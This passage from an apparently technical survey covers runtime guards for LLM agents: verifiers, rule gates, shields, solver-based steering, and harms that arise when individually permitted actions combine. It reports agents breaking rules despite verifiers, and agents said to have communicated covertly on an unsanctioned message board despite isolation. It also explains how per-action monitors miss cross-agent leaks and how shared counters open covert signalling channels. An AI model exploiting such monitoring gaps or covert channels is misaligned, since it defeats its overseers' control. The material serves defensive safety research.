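| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
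| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Agents with the verifier still completed tasks, but mostly by breaking the rules in other ways. A high interception rate doesn't prevent this, because a single violation makes the whole task unsafe. If an agent proposes ten non-compliant actions and the verifier catches each with probability 0.941, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.941^{10} \approx 46\%$.

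The table also shows that safe success rates were just as low or lower without the verifier, so the verifier didn't cause the low rates. The agents were breaking rules even without a verifier refusing their actions.

Across all the runs with a verifier, agents completed 18.7% of tasks after a rejection, compared with 21.3% when nothing went wrong. Completion fell much further, to 7.7%, when a tool error occurred in the same run as a rejection. GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of the airline tasks in which the verifier had stepped in, close to the 22.7% it completed with no verifier. Sah and colleagues report recovery near zero on retail tasks, but that figure is based on only three safety rejections.

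The "tax" in the title refers to the extra work. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

### When a refusal saves the task

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that refusals can raise even the plain success rate. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even if the airline's rules forbid it. The tool reports no error, so the agent may tell the customer that nothing went wrong while the database is wrong. With GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

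Reddy and colleagues added four short checks written in ordinary code. One reads the booking's fare class, age, insurance and flown segments before any cancellation, and rejects the call if the rules don't allow the cancellation. The agent receives the reason and can plan again.

| GPT-4o mini | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tasks, five attempts each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
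| Repetition with 15 new attempts each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| The 26 tasks in which a gate refused something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| The other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| All five attempts at a task succeed | 8.0% | 26.0% |

The improvement comes mainly from tasks in which a gate refused an action, as we would expect if the gates caused it. The small rise in the other tasks could be chance. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues haven't repeated that experiment.

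In some of these tasks, the agent doesn't need to recover from a refusal. One simulated customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid, and the right outcome is an unchanged booking. In experiments with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, agents with the gate succeeded at this task in 16 of 16 attempts, while those without it succeeded in at most one of 16. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

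The gates varied widely in quality. All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were correct, and it produced most of the gain. A gate for baggage rules was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. On retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden changes, gates did not improve the success rate (62.5% without them and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be chance).

### Replacing the refused action

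A third approach, called shielding, replaces the refused action with a permitted one. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An edit automaton can also substitute actions, but a shield uses a model of the environment to predict what could happen next.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. After opening or closing the valve, the controller must wait three seconds before changing it again. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

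To find such limits, an algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. It computes the set $W$ of states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. In state $g$, after observation $l$, the shield permits the actions

$$\{\,a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\,\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next state. At least one such action always exists, since a state from which every action could lead to disaster wouldn't be in $W$. The shield can offer the controller this list before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield blocks only what it must, given its model of the environment. If the real valve let in 3 litres a second, the guarantee would no longer hold.

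A shield for a language-model agent has to find an action that is both permitted and advances the task. Almost any safe action will do for the next second when controlling a water tank, but a random permitted tool call doesn't help a customer who wants a refund. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield for such agents from a company's written procedures. In the paper's example, an agent must check the distance before booking any trip. If it tries to book a train first, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check with the two cities filled in. MENTOR permits a call only if the agent can still complete the task within the rules afterwards. It also prevents the agent from stopping while the booking is outstanding, up to a limit on the number of calls.

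Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with guards that mainly block actions. They measured the share of 47 office tasks that the open model Gemma 4 completed while following the procedures in all five attempts. The share was 51% without a guard, 28% with the language-model judge DynaGuard, 47% with Progent, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. With so few tasks, the difference between AgentSpec and MENTOR could be chance.

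### Steering the model as it writes

Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), intervenes before the agent has finished proposing a call. It handles rules such as "confirm the customer's identity before looking up an order", which a model would break by writing an order lookup too early.

1. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and translates both the record and the rules into logic.
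2. An SMT solver determines whether any continuation of this record could satisfy the rules.
3. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another, with a penalty on the one that failed. The model may now ask for the identity check.
4. After a set number of failures, the model receives an error message instead of a tool result.

One version of Agent-C needs the model's word probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose these, so for those models Agent-C asks the model again. In both versions, a theorem guarantees that a record that complied with the rules before a call still complies once the call is added.

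With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Kamath and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent also followed the rules, so part of the rise in task success may come from tasks that the agent used to complete by breaking a rule.

They also tried other guards on the same retail tasks. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the results were:

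| Guard | Runs without a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard, a language-model judge | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec rules that reject the call | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

DynaGuard doubled the share of compliant runs but lowered the safe success rate by more than half. Correct refusals can't cause that drop, so false alarms probably did. AgentSpec shows that plain rejection can help if the rules are accurate. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with this model (38.7% against 35.8%).

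### Why the results differ

Weak models partly explain Sah and colleagues' results, but they are probably not the main reason. Agent-C raised Qwen3-8B's safe success rate on retail tasks from 11.3% to 42.1%, and that model is about as small as GLM-4-9B. Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the customers, while Sah and colleagues used a much smaller model, which may also have caused some of their tasks to fail.

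The quality of the check matters more clearly. In Sah and colleagues' design, a small model judged its own proposals, while Reddy and colleagues and Kamath and colleagues applied exact rules to the company's records. Scoring can't account for all of the difference in results. Even when violations are ignored, the small model's verifier barely changed the success rate on the airline tasks, while Reddy and colleagues' gates raised it by 12 percentage points on similar tasks.

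The studies score runs differently, which affects how their results compare. Reddy and colleagues check only whether the final database is right, so a run can succeed even if the agent skipped a required confirmation. Sah and colleagues also check every step, including whether the values the agent used came from the customer or the records. GPT-OSS-20B failed that check on values in 93.7% of retail runs. Kamath and colleagues check only the rules they wrote for Agent-C, which makes a score of 100% possible by design.

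Useful feedback seems to help, though the direct evidence is modest. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents recovered more often when LeanGuard's denials included reasons, but still after fewer than one denial in ten. Stronger models make better use of such text. Anand and colleagues found that written advice sometimes did little for the older Llama 3.1, but that a version of MENTOR that prevents the model from writing forbidden tool names did help. Dantas and colleagues suggest that models make more mistakes after a refusal because their training rarely included refusals. Those mistakes could grow with the square of the number of steps. No study they reviewed tests this idea.

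Feedback can help an agent complete a refused task only if there is a permitted way to do it. In *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), a seller agent in simulated negotiations gets one chance to revise a rejected offer, and 42 of 50 negotiations included a successful revision and ended in a valid agreement. A seller can usually change the price or wording, but an agent whose customer insists on a forbidden refund has no permitted alternative and should decline. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) therefore uses two kinds of feedback. One asks the agent to revise its plan, and the other tells it to stop calling tools and explain why it can't comply.

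An agent that can't find a permitted route should also stop trying at some point. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guard blocks a call permanently after a set number of retries and alerts a person, who receives the whole history. Sah and colleagues' data suggest the retry limit can be low. In more than 95% of cases, a rejection wasn't followed by another in the same turn. Only 28 runs reached three rejections in a row, and just one of those runs succeeded.

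### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine main claims from the 38 studies in their review. They adapted GRADE, a system from medicine with four levels: High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Each claim started at High and lost one level for each of four possible problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, a setting too unlike real use, and too little data. Two claims ended at Moderate and seven at Very Low, which means the true figures for those seven are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones.

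The seven include claims on both sides of the argument about refusals. The verifier-tax claim lost three levels because it rests on one study of one kind of simulated task, which gives no confidence interval for its main figures. The claim that runtime enforcement achieves full compliance, which rests on Agent-C and AgentSpec, also lost three levels.

The review's wording of the first claim, "Enforcement reduces SSR", is stronger than its source supports. In Sah and colleagues' results, the safe success rate (SSR) was never lower with a verifier than without one. The review is also limited because a single reviewer selected the studies and a later check found 11 relevant papers missing.

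The review's systematic search ended in May 2026, before Reddy et al. and Anand et al. published their results. The finding from Reddy et al. would be rated Low at best under the review's criteria, because it comes from a single study of one airline benchmark.

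## Harm that arises from many permitted actions

A gate can refuse or replace a bad action, but harm can also come from how permitted actions combine, even when every request satisfies the policy and the gate is right to approve each one. This is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that no single permitted action shows.

### What local rules imply

A local rule judges one action with the information that one gate has. A global property is a requirement on the whole run, including the actions of every agent in it. Suppose a run $\sigma$ consists of the actions $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, and $v_i$ is the information the gate has when it judges $a_i$. If the local rule is $L$, a working gate ensures that $L(a_i, v_i)$ holds for every $i$. This guarantees a global property $G$ exactly if

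$$\forall \sigma \in T:\; \bigl(\forall i:\; L(a_i, v_i)\bigr) \Rightarrow \sigma \in G,$$

where $T$ is the set of runs the agents could produce. If the implication fails, there is a run that violates $G$ although every approval in it was correct. A more accurate gate wouldn't help, because the gate made no mistake.

Suppose fifty agents look after a company's software, and each may add up to ten servers to a shared pool whose power supply can carry two hundred. If agent $i$ adds $x_i$ servers, the local rules imply only that

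$$x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_{50} \le 50 \times 10 = 500.$$

Suppose a pre-execution check allows each agent to add ten servers to a pool, and the first twenty agents to do so fill it. The check also approves the next agent's identical request, which overloads the pool. Reviewing that agent's earlier actions wouldn't catch the problem, because it hasn't added any servers before. The check can distinguish this request from the first one only by counting the servers added by all the agents.

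The company could lower the limit to four servers per agent. Since $50 \times 4 = 200$, the local rules would then imply the global one, and the gate would need no shared information. But if only five agents needed servers, they could add just 20 between them, and the gate would raise false alarms by refusing further requests while the pool had room for 180 more.

Engineers can look for such gaps before deployment. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses an SMT solver to search a model of the permitted actions for the shortest sequence that passes every local check but breaks the global policy. On one small model, searches to a depth of twelve steps took less than a tenth of a second. If the solver finds no such sequence, that rules out violations only for the modeled actions and for sequences up to the chosen length.

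### A confidential summary in a shared document

Suppose a company wants no confidential information to leave the company, but it permits one agent to summarize confidential records into a shared document and another to publish shared documents.

| Action | Local rule | Gate's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The summarizer reads the confidential records | It may read them | Allow |
| The summarizer writes a summary into a shared document | It may write to shared documents | Allow |
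| The publisher opens the document | It may read shared documents | Allow |
| The publisher puts the document on the website | It may publish shared documents | Allow |

Each rule is sensible by itself. Whoever wrote the summarizer's rules assumed that shared documents stay inside the company, and whoever wrote the publisher's rules assumed that shared documents contain nothing confidential.

A longer memory of the publisher's own actions wouldn't reveal the problem. In a second run, the summarizer could work from public records and happen to write the same text. The publisher's gate would observe exactly the same things in both runs, so it must allow both publications or block both. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, use this argument to prove that no check limited to one agent's information can reliably detect such violations.

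In one example, a research department's agent logs that it has fixed a bug in the "Titan" module. A marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, receives the log and drafts a customer email about the improvement. Titan is the codename of a secret project, but only the research department's records contain that fact. A more intelligent marketing agent wouldn't necessarily do better, because it couldn't work out the missing fact from the log.

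### More memory, a wider view, or neither

Whether a better gate would help depends on where the relevant information is.

| Source of the harm | Example | Could a gate catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence of actions by one agent | Many small disclosures add up to more than the user agreed to | Yes, if it remembers the agent's earlier actions |
| Interaction through shared state | The published summary, the overloaded pool | Yes, if it covers every agent that uses the document or the pool |
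| A feedback loop | New servers slow down a database, so agents add more servers | In part. It also needs a model of how the system reacts |
| A secret that influences an agent's choices | A scheduling assistant offers different times depending on why its user is busy | Not from one run, unless the owner accepts false alarms |
| Meaning that no rule mentions | Fifty accurate reports to the board, all about successes | No. It has no rule to apply |

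Pandey and colleagues tested the simplest of these cases with one agent, Qwen3-30B, that had access to a calendar. Each disclosure it made was permitted on its own, but the user had consented only to a limited total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the stated purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the total even without a guard, so not every agent will exceed a limit that the rules fail to enforce.

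The feedback loop is harder to prevent. Suppose each agent may add servers whenever responses are slow, and the gate now enforces the limit of two hundred servers. Each new server copies its data from one database as it starts, which slows the database and lengthens response times, so more agents request servers. The service gets worse with every approval, even though the pool never exceeds its limit. If someone has noticed the loop, the gate can refuse new servers while the database is busy. To act before the database slows down, the gate needs a model of how the system reacts, as the shield for the water tank does.

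The gate could store all fifty reports to the board and still be unable to check them for balance, because nobody has written a rule for it. A language model that reads the reports together might notice the omission, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may share which times its user is free, but not why the others are taken. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free in both runs, so each offer is permitted on its own. The requirement is a form of noninterference: the offer must not depend on why a slot is taken. No single run can violate this requirement, so a monitor that judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations, however capable the model behind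 it.

Nine language models checked these steps one action at a time. Eight never blocked anything in 30 trials. The ninth blocked something in three trials, but it also blocked a harmless version once. When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the pair every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

Offers can differ between runs without a leak, because an assistant may choose at random between two free slots. To distinguish chance from a leak, an auditor needs many runs of each kind, and even then gets a statistical answer. The researchers' audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 first seemed to find a leak. When they read the raw outputs, they found that their software had counted a word that happened to differ between the two conditions, while the offered slots were the same.

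### Two secure systems that leak together

Proving a noninterference-style property for every component doesn't prove it for the whole system. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each satisfy such a property while their combination violates it. As with the earlier system that chose unpredictably what to print, the property requires that the possible public outputs not depend on the confidential input.

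McLean (1994) retells the counterexample in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*. In a slightly simplified version, two machines accept confidential jobs and pass each one on after processing it. When a public user sends the command "cancel", a machine that holds no job may print "nothing to cancel" or print nothing. A machine that holds a job prints nothing.

Neither machine reveals anything on its own. The message can appear even if there was a job, because the machine may have already passed the job on, and it can be absent simply because the machine didn't send it.

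Now connect the machines so that each sends its finished jobs to the other. A job that enters the loop never leaves it, so one of the machines always holds it (assuming that the transfer takes no time). If a machine without a job prints the message half the time, the public user sees:

| Messages printed | Nobody submitted a job | Somebody submitted a job |
|---|---|---|
| Neither machine | 25% | 50% |
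| Only the first | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

Two messages prove that nobody submitted a job. Each attempt reveals only about a sixth of a bit on average, but a malicious program with access to confidential data could send a long message by submitting or withholding jobs.

McLean traced the problem to feedback between the machines. If the first machine passes jobs to the second and gets nothing back, the combination keeps the property. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback. They also gave a way to connect systems with feedback while preserving it.

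Some stronger properties still hold when components feed back into each other, without special care. McLean's separability, for example, requires that any confidential history can occur together with any public history. Public events therefore may not influence confidential ones, so the system couldn't record public activity in a confidential audit file. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, lists two others, restrictiveness and forward correctability, and adds a weaker property that still composes. Mantel also shows that a combined system can have a security property that nobody proved for its parts. The simplest example is a system whose confidential and public components are not connected.

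The versions that practical tools check are often less robust. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, studied the one behind tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner, which ignores what an observer learns when a program stops making progress. They showed that running two programs with this property in parallel can produce an insecure system. Take a secret bit $h$ and these two programs:

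`if h = 1 then loop forever; print 0`

`if h = 0 then loop forever; print 1`

The first program can only print 0 and the second can only print 1, so each passes the check, but when they run side by side, they print the secret.

AI agents that answer each other's messages form a feedback connection. If a company connects two agents that each come with a proof of noninterference, it still has to find out which version of noninterference the proofs establish and whether that version still holds when the agents are connected.

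### Agents that know only their own department's rules

Wu and Gong measured how often agents cause harm of the Titan kind. They wrote 200 workflows for 17 agents in seven departments, including 160 workflows whose last step would violate a company policy. Each agent received only the rules its own department would know.

All eight models tested carried out some of the forbidden workflows, from 13.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. The agents often lacked the rule they were breaking, so these figures don't show that the models were careless. When data stayed within one department, the best models broke almost no rules.

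The researchers also compared three kinds of check on the same workflows:

| Check | Violations caught | Harmless workflows blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 48% | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4, judging one action at a time | 74% | 0 of 40 |
| Distributed Sentinel, which consults the other departments | 96% | About 11 of 40 |

The judge's 74% is surprisingly high for violations that are supposed to be invisible locally. Many of the workflows, such as copying personnel data to a private cloud account, probably look suspicious to anyone. The 20 workflows in which an agent infers something restricted from harmless-looking data are a better test of the theory, and neither the judge nor the keyword rules caught any of them.

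Distributed Sentinel places a small program, called a sidecar, next to each agent. When the research agent sends its log, its sidecar attaches a signed reference to the Titan entry in the research department's records. Before the marketing agent can email customers, its sidecar queries the research department's sidecar to check whether the entry may go to outsiders. It receives only a yes or no, so the marketing department doesn't learn the reason for a refusal. The check takes about 106 milliseconds, 90 of them spent identifying which entries a text refers to.

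When applied to the models' actual decisions, Sentinel cut the share of violations to between 3.1% and 6.2%. The remaining violations came mostly from texts that the system had matched to the wrong entry. The paper doesn't report how many harmless workflows Sentinel blocked, but Sentinel's precision and recall imply about 11 of 40, or more than a quarter, which would be hard to tolerate in an office.

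Some of these false alarms may be unavoidable. Wu and Gong describe how "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" can become "Improved login security" after two rewrites. A search for "Titan" would miss the final sentence. A label that follows the source still applies to it, even though the sentence may be safe to publish. The system also assumes that nobody has hijacked the agents. The sample code in the paper's appendix has hand-written rules for some of the benchmark's kinds of violation, so the system may do worse on new kinds.

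A failure in a system with several agents may come from a single agent rather than from their interaction. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose testing this by removing the interaction and running the system again. If the harm remains much the same, the system inherited it from a single agent. If it becomes rarer or milder, the interaction amplified it, and if it disappears, the combination created it. The test doesn't suit harms such as collusion, which can't be defined for one agent. After examining 44 evaluations and benchmarks, they concluded that isolating the effect of interaction is still an open problem.

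Individually permitted actions can cause harm in combination. Harmless fragments of a prompt can become dangerous when someone joins them, and truthful reports can lead a group of agents to a false belief. Voting isn't a reliable remedy. If five agents use the same model and the same source, their agreement may be little stronger evidence than one agent's opinion.

### Writing down what each agent relies on

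The summarizer and the publisher failed because their rules rested on assumptions that nobody compared. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes such assumptions part of the proof. Write $\langle A\rangle\, M\, \langle P\rangle$ for the statement that any system that contains the component $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$. The basic rule is

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle P\rangle \qquad\quad \langle \mathrm{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A\rangle}{\langle \mathrm{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P\rangle}$$

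If $M_1$ ensures $P$ as long as $A$ holds, and $M_2$ ensures $A$ without relying on anything, then the two running together ensure $P$.

Let $M_1$ be the publisher, $M_2$ the summarizer, $P$ the requirement that no confidential information leaves the company, and $A$ the assumption that shared documents contain nothing confidential. The publisher satisfies $P$ as long as $A$ holds, but the summarizer doesn't guarantee $A$, because it is permitted to write confidential summaries into shared documents. The proof therefore fails before either agent has run, and the company can decide which agent's permissions to change.

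With fifty agents, each one usually relies on all the others. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent $i$ an obligation $\varphi_i$ and lets it assume that the others keep theirs:

$$\Bigl\langle \bigwedge_{j \ne i} \varphi_j \Bigr\rangle\; i\; \langle \varphi_i \rangle$$

If two agents each promise to release a file once the other has released its own, the promises are circular, and both agents can wait forever without breaking either one. The paper therefore limits the obligations to safety properties. Circular reasoning about safety properties is sound if each agent must keep its obligation as long as the others have kept theirs so far, because then no agent can be the first to break one.

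The hard part is finding obligations strong enough to imply the global property that still leave the agents room to work. For the servers, a fixed division again gives each agent four, and adding a fifty-first agent would make the total wrong. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) reduces the work by letting engineers reuse the proofs for a group of components in a larger system, though they must still check whether the parts of each new combination are compatible.

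A language model's behavior can't be guaranteed with certainty unless a gate enforces the guarantee. *Position* (2026) argues for contracts whose assumptions and guarantees hold with a stated probability. But if each of fifty agents independently meets its guarantee in 99.9% of runs, all fifty do so in only about 95% of runs. Contracts also don't protect a global property that nobody has written down.

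### One budget for all agents

A more flexible solution for the server pool is a single counter shared by all fifty agents. It works like the spending cap for one payment program and has the same short proof, provided that the test and the addition are one indivisible step. Five busy agents can then use the whole pool if the others need nothing.

If two agents don't share a running total of spending, they can make payments that each fit the remaining budget but together exceed it. Database researchers call this write skew. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) recommends that agents only propose such payments, and that a component with access to the whole state decide on them.

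A shared counter makes every agent depend on one component. If the counter fails, the gate must refuse all requests or lose its guarantee. One agent can also use up the budget before the others make a request. Refusals also leak information. An agent that is refused ten servers learns that the others have already taken more than 190, and two agents with no other connection could signal to each other by filling and emptying the pool. The counter may thus weaken noninterference even as it enforces a safety property.

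Products are only beginning to cover multi-agent systems. InfoQ reports that rules for handoffs and locks between agents are on Dogwood's roadmap. *QuadSentinel* (2025) already checks whole runs of a multi-agent system against rules it derives from a written policy. Its guard is a team of agents, one of which tracks the system's state, so a tracking error can lead to a wrong verdict.

### Keeping agents apart

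If interaction causes the harm, a designer can remove the interaction. McLean proved that systems that run side by side without interacting keep the information-flow properties that each of them has. The summarizer could write to a folder that the publisher can't open. The scheduling assistant could receive a calendar that shows only free and busy times, so its offers can't depend on why a time is busy.

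Isolation removes whatever benefit the connection provided. An assistant with no access to the reasons its user is busy can't suggest moving a lunch to make room for a client. Isolation also has no effect on harm that passes through the outside world. Fifty agents that have never exchanged a message can still overload the pool, because each adds its servers independently.

Isolation can also fail. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

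### Trying out the whole system

Before release, a company can run all its agents together on copies of its tools and data. This is one of the few ways to discover a feedback loop that nobody suspected, because testers only have to notice a symptom, such as a slow database. The simulation takes a lot of computing and must closely match real conditions, since ten agents on a quiet day wouldn't overload a pool that fifty agents overload on a busy one.

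The results are also statistical. If $n$ independent runs show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Pandey and colleagues found no leaks in 80 test episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the true leak rate could still be as high as 3.7%. A company would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to bring that upper bound below one in ten thousand, and the bound would still apply only to conditions like those in the simulation. *Position* argues more broadly that nobody can list all the ways such agents might fail, so tests alone can't provide systematic assurance.

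Distributed Sentinel runs a much smaller simulation before each action. It applies the action's expected changes to a copy of one department's records and checks the result against that department's rules. This takes little enough computation to run every time, but it doesn't include the other agents' reactions, which drive feedback loops.

### Watching totals

A monitor can instead track system-wide quantities, such as the number of servers, spending per hour or the database's response time, and halt the agents when any quantity goes out of range. It doesn't need to identify the cause, so it can catch combinations of actions that nobody foresaw.

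The monitor needs a margin, like the one that lets a car switch to its braking controller in time. If it reads the pool's size every $d$ seconds and the agents can add at most $r$ servers per second, it must stop further additions at

$$200 - r\,d$$

servers. With three servers per second and a reading every ten seconds, that is 170. If all fifty agents can add ten servers at the same moment, no positive threshold is low enough, because five hundred servers could arrive between two readings. The monitor then depends on a gate that limits how fast the agents may act.

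When a monitor raises an alarm, there may be no offender to stop, since every agent has followed its rules. Stopping all of them also stops useful work, and stopping only some requires priorities that the policy doesn't set. Yang and colleagues point out that monitoring events across many agents also concentrates sensitive data and control in one place, which then needs its own protection.

Totals are also a poor guide to harm from a single event. Publishing the confidential summary adds one page to a website that may publish dozens a day, and halting the agents after someone has read it doesn't make it secret again.
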